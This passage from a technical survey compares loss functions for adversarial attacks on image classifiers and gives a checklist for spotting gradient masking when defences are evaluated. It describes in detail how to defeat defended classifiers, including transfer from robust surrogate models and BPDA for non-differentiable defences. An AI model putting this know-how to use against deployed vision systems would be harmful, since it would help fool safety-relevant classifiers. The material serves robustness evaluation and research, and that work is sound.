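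Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that untargeted transfer success at 16/255 may reflect damage to the image, since heavy distortion lowers accuracy on many models whether or not they share a weakness. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255 or targeted attacks at 16/255, and count only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The results in the table are for targeted attacks at 16/255, so generic distortion is unlikely to explain them. However, they do not carry over to small budgets, since Wang and colleagues found that most attacks had a targeted transfer rate of nearly 0% at 4/255.

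Wang and colleagues also found that a shared architecture predicts transfer poorly. Attacks transferred weakly between a standard network and a robust one of the same design, while robust networks of different designs could be more vulnerable to each other's adversarial inputs. An attacker facing an adversarially trained target may therefore gain more from choosing a robust surrogate than from changing the loss. Wang and colleagues used ordinary PGD with cross-entropy to attack classifiers.

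Wang and colleagues report their highest transfer rates for purification defences, which try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. An attack built on one such defence succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The surrogate and the target shared a classifier and differed only in the purifier, so an attacker who does not know the classifier should expect a lower rate. They argue that sharing a classifier does not by itself ensure transfer, because attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones.

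Another approach changes the surrogate instead of the loss. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue that ordinary attacks overfit to peculiarities of the surrogate. Their method, BMAT, changes the image to raise the loss while temporarily adjusting the surrogate's weights to lower it, so the perturbation has to work against a changing model. BMAT also uses feedback from a second model to learn a good starting perturbation, then runs a standard iterative attack from there on the original surrogate.

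The paper reports that adding BMAT to 16 existing attacks increased attack success on ImageNet by 26.2% across ten target networks. Some of that gain may come from the extra model rather than the optimisation. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the second model was Inception v3, and two of the ten targets were adversarially trained versions of Inception v3.

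## Choosing between the objectives

All of these losses take about the same time per step. Ozbulak and colleagues found the margin loss only about 3% slower than the fastest alternative in their ImageNet tests. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of steps and restarts for each loss and measures the resulting robust accuracy. No loss is best for every model by this measure. Logit losses avoid some severe failures of cross-entropy, but cross-entropy matches or beats them on many ordinary networks.

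### Scores at equal cost

The largest early comparison comes from Croce and Hein, who ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps with five restarts on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The first row of the table gives their averages. The second row is the average of their results for 37 of the models, leaving out the six on which the three losses disagreed most.

| Models | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
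|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |
| Without the six most uneven | 52.4% | 51.4% | 51.8% |

Three of the 43 models account for about three quarters of cross-entropy's average deficit against the margin loss. One, a CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial training, kept 85.58% accuracy under cross-entropy and less than 1% under either the margin loss or DLR. Another, Atzmon and colleagues' network, has very large logits and kept 78.94% under cross-entropy, about 40% under the margin loss and 44.50% under DLR. The third is an MNIST model. Cross-entropy was stronger than the margin loss on at least 14 models, including the CIFAR-10 network from the original PGD paper, which kept 44.56% accuracy under cross-entropy and about 45.6% under the margin loss.

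DLR's lead over the margin loss also depends on a few models. On three CIFAR-10 defences, DLR left accuracy 14 to 27 points lower than the margin loss did, but on the remaining 40 models it was weaker by about 0.4 points on average. Comparing the best result from any version of PGD, Croce and Hein report that the margin loss can be up to 21 points worse than DLR but is never more than 5 points better. That makes DLR the safer choice for an unfamiliar model, though usually not the stronger one. For models trained against L2 changes, they found only marginal differences between the losses.

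Yu and colleagues compared the same losses in 2025 using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a decreasing step size. They also tested MIFPE, which rescales the logits at every step before computing cross-entropy. The table shows some of their robust accuracies next to those from AutoAttack, which took at least 4,900 steps per image.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | AutoAttack |
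|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82% | 86.96% | 87.42% | 86.60% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled data | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.73% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues' network | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 39.76% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation | 33.09% | 30.74% | 31.13% | 29.32% | 28.86% |
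| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 29.22% |

The margin loss beat DLR on all 30 models in the comparison, sometimes by only 0.01 points, and cross-entropy beat the margin loss on 12 of them. MIFPE was the strongest of the four losses on 28. On most of the CIFAR-10 models, it came within half a point of AutoAttack with about a fiftieth of the steps. On the network trained with MMA, Ding and colleagues' method, however, every untargeted loss left accuracy more than seven points above AutoAttack's figure, so a better untargeted loss is not enough there.

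### Confidence and the size of the logits

On CIFAR-10 at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, cross-entropy tends to beat the margin loss on the less robust models. In Yu and colleagues' results, it won on three of 15 models, the three with the lowest accuracy under cross-entropy. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran Auto-PGD on 19 models. Cross-entropy beat the margin loss on four, all with accuracies between 45% and 52%, while the margin loss was stronger on all 13 models above 54%. Many of the same models appear in both studies, so the two results are not independent. Croce and Hein's results include exceptions to this pattern in both directions.

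The classifier's confidence may explain the pattern. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, so the attack concentrates on one or two wrong classes when they hold most of the wrong-class probability, and spreads over many when the probabilities are flatter. Schwinn and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.948 for the MMA network, on which cross-entropy did better, and an average of 0.666 for the models with ordinary logits. None of these papers tests the explanation directly, and rounding can also make cross-entropy fail on a very confident network.

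Logits that are too small cause a different failure. In one network from the same study, all the logits were close to zero and the most confident prediction was below 0.51. Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 52.33% with cross-entropy, 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with DLR. Rescaling the logits before the softmax lowered the accuracy under cross-entropy to 18.29%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss that barely changes between steps. But sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, so its direction is a more likely cause. When the probabilities are nearly equal, cross-entropy tries to raise the logits of all the wrong classes at once. Neither explanation covers the margin loss, because rescaling the logits doesn't change its sign steps.

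Their own loss, Jitter, measures the distance between the rescaled probabilities and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the probabilities so that the attack tries different wrong classes. It reduced this network's accuracy to 7.54%. Jitter was the strongest loss on all 19 models, but on the other 18 its lead over the best of the three older losses was typically about half a point and never more than 2.3 points. It also requires choosing two extra settings, the scale of the logits and the amount of noise.

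### When the strongest rival is the wrong one

The margin loss uses only the wrong class with the largest logit, which may be harder to reach than a class with a slightly smaller logit. For example, at x = (3, 0.99) the four-class linear classifier has logits (6, 1.98, 2.01, −2.01), so the margin loss uses class 3, whose logit is 0.03 above that of class 2. Reaching class 3 takes an L-infinity budget of about 2, while reaching class 2 takes only 1.005. The table shows attacks that start from this input with a budget of 1.2.

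| Loss | Input gradient at the start | End point | Logits at the end | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.053, 0.017) | (1.8, 2.19) | (3.6, 4.38, −0.39, 0.39) | 2 (wrong) |
| Margin loss | (−1, −1) | (1.8, −0.21) | (3.6, −0.42, 2.01, −2.01) | 1 (right) |
| DLR | (0.245, −0.743) | (1.8, −0.21) | (3.6, −0.42, 2.01, −2.01) | 1 (right) |

The margin attack lowers both features. This reduces class 1's logit but leaves class 3's at 2.01. It also makes class 2 less competitive with every step, so the attack never switches to class 2. Extra steps do not help because the input is already at a corner of the permitted region.

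Cross-entropy weights classes 2 and 3 almost equally because their probabilities are 0.0173 and 0.0178. The second feature has a weight of 2 in class 2 and −1 in class 3, so the combined gradient increases that feature and the attack succeeds. MIFPE follows the same direction.

DLR does worse at first than the margin loss because it also pushes down the third-largest logit, which here belongs to class 2. The attack begins by raising the first feature, which increases the true class's logit. Once the second feature is below zero, the attack lowers the first feature too and ends in the same corner as the margin attack.

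A random start often solves the problem. From a random point in the permitted region, the margin attack succeeds about half the time and the cross-entropy attack about 60% of the time. Ten restarts with the margin loss would therefore all fail only about one time in a thousand. Restarts may help less on images, for the same reason as with rounding errors.

Xia and colleagues observed that cross-entropy can raise the scores of several rival classes without getting any of them past the true class. The margin loss avoids this by concentrating on one rival, which helps most near the decision boundary, when the attack no longer has to search for the rival that is easiest to reach.

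### Attacking each wrong class in turn

An attacker can avoid choosing a rival by running a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeping any success. Gowal and colleagues proposed an attack of this kind, MultiTargeted, in 2019. It relies on an identity, since the order of two maximisations does not matter:

max over δ of max_{i≠y} (z_i − z_y) = max_{i≠y} of max over δ of (z_i − z_y)

The left side is the best possible value of the margin loss. A gradient method that works on it directly has to use the gradient for whichever rival class currently has the highest logit. The right side corresponds to fixing a rival class i, finding the input change that maximizes z_i − z_y, and repeating this for each of the other rivals. For a linear classifier, this procedure finds the exact answer, because z_i − z_y is linear in the input and one sign step reaches its maximum. At (3, 0.99), the attack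 aimed at class 3 fails and the one aimed at class 2 succeeds.

In a deep network, each targeted attack can still stop at a poor local maximum, but its target class stays fixed throughout. Croce and Hein compared five restarts of untargeted DLR with a targeted attack on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

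| CIFAR-10 model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD adversarial training | 46.03% | 44.28% | 1.75 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.64% | 43.22% | 3.42 |
| MMA training | 50.26% | 41.74% | 8.52 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 48.41% | 35.93% | 12.48 |

The targeted attack took 900 steps per image and the untargeted one 500, so the extra computation may explain a small part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 or 12 points. On MNIST, the untargeted version with restarts did better on six of nine models, though never by more than 1.41 points. Random restarts may matter more there because the budget of 0.3 covers a much larger share of the pixel range.

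Schwinn and colleagues offer another argument for targeting. Across their 19 models, most errors under untargeted DLR attacks fell into a few classes. Of about 1,000 cat images, an average of 243 were classified as dogs and only 8 as cars. The gains from targeted attacks are better evidence that the untargeted attack overlooked easier classes. The error counts alone do not show this, because a dog may well be the easiest mistake to produce from a cat.

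Targeting every wrong class becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet, AutoAttack still targets only nine of the 999 wrong classes, choosing those with the highest scores on the clean image. It can therefore fail on an image if the easiest wrong class to reach ranks below those nine.

### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss can also fail when the rival class is chosen correctly. Its input gradient has two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If one part is much larger near the starting point, it determines the direction of the step, even if following the other part would have made more progress. Ma and colleagues (2020) call this problem imbalanced gradients.

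Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel by any δ between −1 and 1. The rival class's logit is 2 + 2δ. The true class's logit is 3 + 4δ when δ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and is constant outside that range, at 2.6 below it and 3.4 above it.

| δ | Rival's logit | True class's logit | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| −0.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

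At δ = 0 the slope of the margin loss is 2 − 4 = −2, so an attack with small steps lowers the pixel. It stops near δ = −0.1, where the loss is −0.8 and the classifier is still correct. An attack that maximized only the rival's logit would move the pixel to δ = 1 and succeed.

The remedy, Margin Decomposition, splits the attack into two stages. In the first, some runs only raise the rival class's logit and others only lower the true class's. In the second, every run starts from the point it reached in the first and maximises the full margin. The first stage does not need to produce an adversarial input, only a better starting point for the second.

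Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, keep these two stages but replace logits with probabilities, using the loss p_r − p_y, where y is the true class and r is the most probable other class. They report that it outperforms existing individual attacks on top-ranked robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

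That result seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner's test, where a targeted version of the same loss often failed because the length of its gradient varied so much. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so this problem largely disappears. It returns when the logits are so large that the probabilities round to 0 and 1, so this loss is as risky as cross-entropy on a network like Atzmon and colleagues'.

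The gradient of the probability margin also shows how it relates to the older losses:

gradient of (p_r − p_y) = p_y × gradient of (−log p_y) + p_r × gradient of (log p_r)

The first term is the untargeted cross-entropy attack and the second is a targeted attack toward the strongest rival. With equal weights, their sum would be the gradient of the margin loss, because −log p_y + log p_r = z_r − z_y. Early in the attack, when p_y is close to 1, the combined gradient weights the wrong classes much as cross-entropy does, but gives the strongest rival about twice the weight. Near the end, as p_r approaches p_y, only the true class and its strongest rival still contribute, as in the margin loss.

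Counting the leading class twice can still give it too much weight. At (3, 0.99), the probability margin has an input gradient of (−0.068, −0.002), so a sign step lowers both features and the attack fails, as the margin attack does.

### Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with DLR

A simpler way to get the same sequence is to change the loss during the run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), computed the first gradient of Auto-PGD from cross-entropy and all later ones from DLR. The first gradient has a large effect because Auto-PGD's large first step moves every pixel to the edge of its permitted range, so cross-entropy determines the corner from which DLR starts.

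They also tested the reverse order and a refined version called A+. All the untargeted attacks in the table used 100 steps and one run on wide residual networks. The times are for the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s | 43.01% | 36.45% |
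| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 31.28% |

On CIFAR-10, A+ comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Most of its improvement over plain DLR comes from the first gradient. The gap is larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where A+ left 64.72% accuracy and the targeted attack left 64.02%.

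The example at (3, 0.99) shows one reason for the order. Starting with a cross-entropy step leads to (1.8, 2.19), which already fools the classifier. If the first step uses DLR instead, it leads to (4.2, −0.21), where class 3's logit is far above class 2's. Cross-entropy then gives class 2 almost no weight, lowers the first feature and ends at (1.8, −0.21), still in class 1.

The example does not explain everything, because the reverse order, with DLR for the first step and cross-entropy for the rest, beat pure cross-entropy on all eight models where Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested it. A first step from DLR therefore helped more than it hurt. The loss used in the remaining steps has a larger effect, when the attack has to push one rival class past the true class. The reverse order uses cross-entropy for those steps and scores close to pure cross-entropy.

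A+ adds a few steps between the first gradient and the main DLR phase. In these steps, it finds the tenth-ranked class for each image and maximises the sign-reversed targeted DLR loss for that class. This lowers the class's logit. Because of the loss's denominator, it also lowers the true class's logit and raises those of the third- and fourth-ranked classes, so more classes remain candidates for the misclassification. The attack tracks the share of images in a batch whose tenth-ranked class stays the same from one step to the next, and switches to ordinary DLR at the first unusually large rise in that share. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried only the tenth rank and say that the choice needs more study.

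Xie and colleagues may have arrived at a similar sequence in a different way. Their main comparison used a single run of 100 steps, with 25 in the first stage. In the algorithm as printed, the first stage of a single run uses only the term that lowers p_y. Lowering p_y gives the same sign steps as raising the cross-entropy, −log p_y, so the attack would follow cross-entropy for 25 steps and the probability margin for 75.

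Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing untargeted DLR with their hybrid in AutoAttack, but their own results show little benefit when the targeted DLR attack also runs, as it does in AutoAttack's standard version. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was then between 67.25% and 67.31%, whichever untargeted attack was used. The hybrid is more useful when running the targeted attack would take too much compute, for example when testing many versions of a model during development.

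### Finding the smallest change

Comparisons at a fixed budget do not show which loss produces the smallest change, and the results of two studies of targeted attacks appear to conflict. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, the logit objective needed less L2 distortion than one based on cross-entropy. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and found that cross-entropy changed the label fastest and with the least L2 distortion.

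The experiment had two versions. The first multiplied every gradient by the same constant. The second rescaled each step so that all the losses changed the image by the same total amount. The table gives the average number of steps before the label changed.

| Loss | Same multiplier | Same change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
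| Target's logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Margin loss | 126 | 95 |

Cross-entropy is the fastest when step sizes are equal. The sign method looks fastest with a common multiplier only because its steps are much larger. The number of steps varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 28 for cross-entropy and 52 for the margin loss.

Several differences between the studies can explain why their results differ. Carlini and Wagner's search is sensitive to changes in the gradient's length because it balances the loss against a distance term. Ozbulak and colleagues removed this sensitivity by fixing the size of every step. They also stopped counting when the label changed, before the targeted cross-entropy gradient fades enough to hinder the attack.

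The papers also used different losses. Ozbulak and colleagues minimised the usual targeted cross-entropy, −log p_t, which may not be the version that Carlini and Wagner tested. They also weighted the two parts of the margin loss to reach a lead of κ = 20, aiming for a confident misclassification, while Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to look for the misclassified input nearest the original.

At the start of a targeted attack, the two losses should behave almost identically, since both raise the target class's logit and lower the original class's. With steps of equal size, cross-entropy can gain an advantage only later, when several classes compete with the target, or because of the extra weighting in the margin loss. The difference between 55 and 95 steps is therefore weak evidence against the ordinary margin loss with κ = 0. When the goal is the smallest change to the input, step size and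 the search for the constant c probably matter more than the choice between these two losses.

### Which objective to use

For a published robustness figure, the evaluator should combine losses, because one often works where another fails. AutoAttack combines untargeted cross-entropy and targeted DLR attacks with Square Attack and FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. If the evaluator can run only one of the four, targeted DLR is the safest. In Croce and Hein's main tests, it was never more than 12 points weaker than the best of the four, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points weaker.

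Classifiers with a random component are an exception. They can give the same image different labels on different runs, so an attack has to move the image well past the decision boundary to fool them consistently. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and found cross-entropy stronger than untargeted DLR in all nine tests. On one of these classifiers, accuracy fell to 11.69% with cross-entropy and 15.88% with DLR. They attribute cross-entropy's success to the way it keeps reducing confidence in the true class.

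| Situation | Objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published robust accuracy, with the weights | AutoAttack, which includes cross-entropy and targeted DLR | Each loss fails badly on some models |
| Quick test during development | MIFPE, or cross-entropy followed by DLR | Close to targeted results on most models for the cost of one untargeted run |
| Very large logits | Margin loss, DLR or MIFPE | Cross-entropy loses its gradient to rounding |
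| Logits close to zero | DLR, or cross-entropy on rescaled logits | Plain cross-entropy raises all the wrong classes at once |
| Several wrong classes nearly tied | Targeted attacks on each of them | The margin loss and DLR may follow the wrong rival |
| Two classes | Margin loss or MIFPE | DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form four |
| Hundreds of classes or more | Targeted DLR on the top nine wrong classes | Attacking every class costs too much |
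| Random component in the classifier | Untargeted cross-entropy with averaged gradients | It continues to lower confidence in the true class |
| L2 budget | Any of the losses, preferably targeted | The differences are usually within a point |
| Smallest change to one image | Carlini–Wagner objective with κ = 0 | Its gradient needs less rebalancing against the distance term |
| Adversarial training | Cross-entropy | It matches the loss that the training minimises |
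| Scores but no weights, using Square Attack | Margin loss if untargeted, cross-entropy if targeted | Targeted attacks needed more queries with the margin loss |
| Transfer from a surrogate to a chosen class | Target's logit alone, or cross-entropy on rescaled logits | Plain cross-entropy stalls after it succeeds on the surrogate |

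## Checking that a robustness result is real

A high robust accuracy can mean that the classifier is hard to fool or that the attack failed. A common cause of failure is gradient masking, where adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients don't help the attack find them. The seven checks below test for masking and for ordinary coding mistakes, starting with those that take the least work. They can show that the measured robust accuracy is too high but can't prove that it is right.

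### 1. Confirm that the model returns logits

Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, while the cross-entropy functions in common libraries expect logits and apply a softmax themselves. If the evaluator passes probabilities to such a function, the softmax runs twice and the loss becomes:

loss = −p_y + log(sum_j exp(p_j))

With four classes, a classifier that is certain and right outputs 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The loss is then −1 + log(e + 3), or about 0.744. If the classifier is certain and wrong, the loss is log(e + 3), or about 1.744.

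All other outputs give values within this range. Let q be the output of the second softmax. Moving a little probability from the true class to class j changes the loss at the rate 1 + q_j − q_y, which is always positive, so the loss is lowest when p_y = 1. The loss is also convex in p, so it is highest when a single class has all the probability. The range is always 1 wide, running from 1.461 to 2.461 for ten classes and from 5.909 to 6.909 for a thousand.

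The symptom is therefore high cross-entropy even on clean images that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. In the four-class example at (3, 2), it is 0.835 instead of 0.134. An even quicker check is to look at the outputs, which are probabilities if they all lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 on every image.

The harm from this error depends on the attack. An untargeted cross-entropy attack on the example keeps nearly the same direction, and its logit gradient shrinks by only about a third. In a targeted attack on class 4, the target's entry in the logit gradient falls from −0.999 to about −0.001, because the extra softmax multiplies it by the target's tiny probability. The attack then mostly raises class 2. The margin loss becomes a difference between probabilities, so it saturates along with cross-entropy and no longer provides an independent test.

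Removing the model's final softmax or taking the logarithm of its output fixes the problem, although the logarithm cannot recover probabilities that have already rounded to zero. A model that returns log-probabilities needs no change, because applying softmax to them gives the original probabilities.

### 2. Count the zeros in the input gradient

The next check is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input on a batch of correctly classified images and count the entries that are exactly zero. If nearly all entries are zero, PGD without a random start returns the original images, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. With a random start, the attack only adds random noise. Some zeros are normal, so the count should be compared with the count for an undefended network of the same design.

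*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, works through such a case. The model is an MNIST classifier trained with defensive distillation, and the attack is PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, 200 steps of size 0.005 and no random start. The model classifies every test image correctly before the attack, and its robust accuracy is 1.00.

The tutorial considers two explanations for the attack's failure: a step size that is too small and a gradient of zero. The step size is large enough, since 200 steps of 0.005 can move a pixel by 1.0, more than three times the budget. To test the second explanation, the tutorial records the size of the gradient at every step, and it attributes the failure to a saturated softmax. Replacing the loss with the difference between logits, while keeping all other settings the same, reduces robust accuracy to 0.00.

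The tutorial ends with a second way to show that the distilled network is vulnerable. It runs the original PGD attack on the teacher network, whose outputs the distilled network learned to imitate. The resulting images reduce both networks' accuracy to 0.00. The tutorial uses only three images, so each accuracy it reports means that a network classified all three correctly or none. It demonstrates the procedure, but the evidence about distillation comes from Carlini and Wagner's larger tests.

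An evaluator who finds a zero gradient should next differentiate a single logit with respect to the input. If the logits have usable gradients and the loss does not, the problem is in the softmax or the loss, and a logit loss should fix it. If the logits' gradients are zero, every loss computed from them will also have a zero gradient.

### 3. Rescale the logits and run the attack again

Dividing the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 doesn't change any predicted label, so it can't change the true robust accuracy. If the accuracy measured with cross-entropy drops sharply at one of these scales, as it did on Atzmon and colleagues' network, the original figure was an artefact of the softmax. The evaluator can keep the lowest result.

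If rescaling the logits changes robust accuracy by only a percentage point or two, that is weaker evidence of gradient masking than a large change, because rescaling also changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes. The lower accuracy is still the better estimate of robustness.

The DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, so a DLR attack run with the same random seed should give almost identical results at every scale. A large difference suggests that the code still applies a softmax to the logits before computing the loss, which is the mistake the first check is meant to detect.

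### 4. Run cross-entropy and a logit loss

Attacks that use different losses can fool the model on different images, so an image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. For example, if each of two attacks leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified but only 45 are correctly classified under both, robust accuracy is 45%. Taking the lower of the two overall accuracies would overstate it as 60%.

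*Bilateral Adversarial Training* reported 66.9% robust accuracy for one of its networks. Croce and Hein measured 69.62% on that network with cross-entropy, but only 29.73% with targeted DLR and 29.10% with FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The figure fell to 26.93% when they added Square Attack and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

When two reasonable losses give robust accuracies 40 points apart, as cross-entropy and DLR do here, the higher figure reflects a failed attack. The evaluator should find out why it failed before trusting the lower figure.

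### 5. Add an attack that uses no gradients

A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more. If Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, fools the model on more images than a gradient attack does, the gradient attack has missed adversarial inputs. Comparing Square Attack with gradient attacks that use cross-entropy and logit losses helps locate the fault. The table gives accuracies from Croce and Hein for three CIFAR-10 networks.

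| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% |
| Xiao and colleagues, k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% |

The first row shows the normal pattern. On the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, Square Attack left accuracy 6 to 14 points higher than targeted DLR did. In the second row, Square Attack beats cross-entropy but not DLR, so switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR is enough.

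It beats both in the third row. Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can change which activations survive, so the output jumps and the gradient gives little information about the output a short distance away. FAB failed completely on this network, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. Even Square Attack's usual run was too short. With twice the queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with the 52.4% that the developers had reported.

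A narrow win for Square Attack shows only that the gradient attacks missed some inputs, not that the defence relies on masking. On MNIST, Square Attack matched or beat every gradient attack on all nine networks, by up to 5.6 points, yet several of those networks had been adversarially trained and still withstood a large share of attacks.

A second test without the target's gradients is to generate adversarial inputs on another network and try them on the target. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) included such a transfer attack in *Strength in Numbers* because it doesn't need those gradients, but they warned that the result depends heavily on how similar the two networks are. A failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

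**AutoAttack** combines this check with the previous one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The table shows how each attack performed alone on 49 networks without random components.

| Component | Run per image | Networks left below their reported accuracy | Largest shortfall against the best component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted cross-entropy | 100 steps, no restarts | 21 | 89 points |
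| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries, one run | 17 | 70 points |

FAB minimises the size of the change, whereas the other attacks maximise a loss within a budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat and moves towards it. It uses the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it.

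The four attacks together lowered the reported robustness of 13 networks by more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The worst case was an MNIST defence that fell from 64.25% to zero. The evaluator doesn't have to tune any settings, which matters because the person testing a defence is often the person who proposed it.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later results support this. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to build ensembles of attacks. The program starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever attack and number of steps gains the most successes per extra step. On 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the resulting ensembles improved on the best known evaluation in 29 cases, without being adapted to any particular defence.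 A defence that scores well against AutoAttack may therefore be less robust than its score suggests.

### 6. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey image. The classifier gives that image one label, so on ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every input the same label.

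If measured accuracy levels off well above these limits, the attack is failing. It should be repaired with more steps, different step sizes, restarts or another loss, and then rerun at the original budget. Accuracy at the large budgets does not measure whether the classifier is useful, since a person could not label a grey square either.

Attack length needs the same check. Grefenstette and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training seemed to regain robustness late in training when tested with short attacks. Longer attacks reduced their accuracy to nearly zero.

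A plateau as the budget grows is one of several signs of masking described by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack searches the same region with more information, so it should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
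- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

These signs appear when masking is severe enough to spoil an attack visibly. A defence can mask its gradients and show none of them.

Loss curves are a poor substitute for these tests, because the loss can level off smoothly even when a network has no robustness. Durgule recorded the cross-entropy at each PGD step for three small networks, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The average loss rose steadily and then levelled off in all three, although the ordinary network's robust accuracy was zero.

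Durgule plotted the curves of the two adversarially trained networks at a budget of 0.1. The curves were similar, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, and so were the networks' robust accuracies at that budget, 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, however, the robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. A well-behaved curve at one budget therefore does not show whether robustness will collapse at the next.

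Gradient direction was no better as a guide. At the first step, consecutive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. The second network was more robust even though its gradients were less stable. These results come from one small architecture on pictures of clothing, but a single counterexample is enough to show that robustness doesn't require stable gradients.

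### 7. Write an attack adapted to the defence

The last check takes the most work, because it depends on how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues divide masked gradients into three kinds. Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative, stochastic gradients from randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients from very deep computations. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on masking. Attacks adapted to those seven broke six completely and one partly.

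Switching to a logit loss doesn't help if the gradient becomes zero below the last layer. Suppose the four-class classifier first rounds each input feature to the nearest 0.1. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so by the chain rule the input gradient of any loss is also zero there, including cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this. The adversarial input (2.4, 2.6) still fools the classifier, because rounding leaves it unchanged.

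Attackers usually handle such an operation with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack uses the real defence to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Rounding barely changes its input, so the attacker can treat the derivative of rounding as 1. The margin loss then again has the gradient (−2, 2), and one sign step with a budget of 0.6 reaches (2.4, 2.6). BPDA works less well when the defence changes the image so much that no simple function approximates the defence closely.

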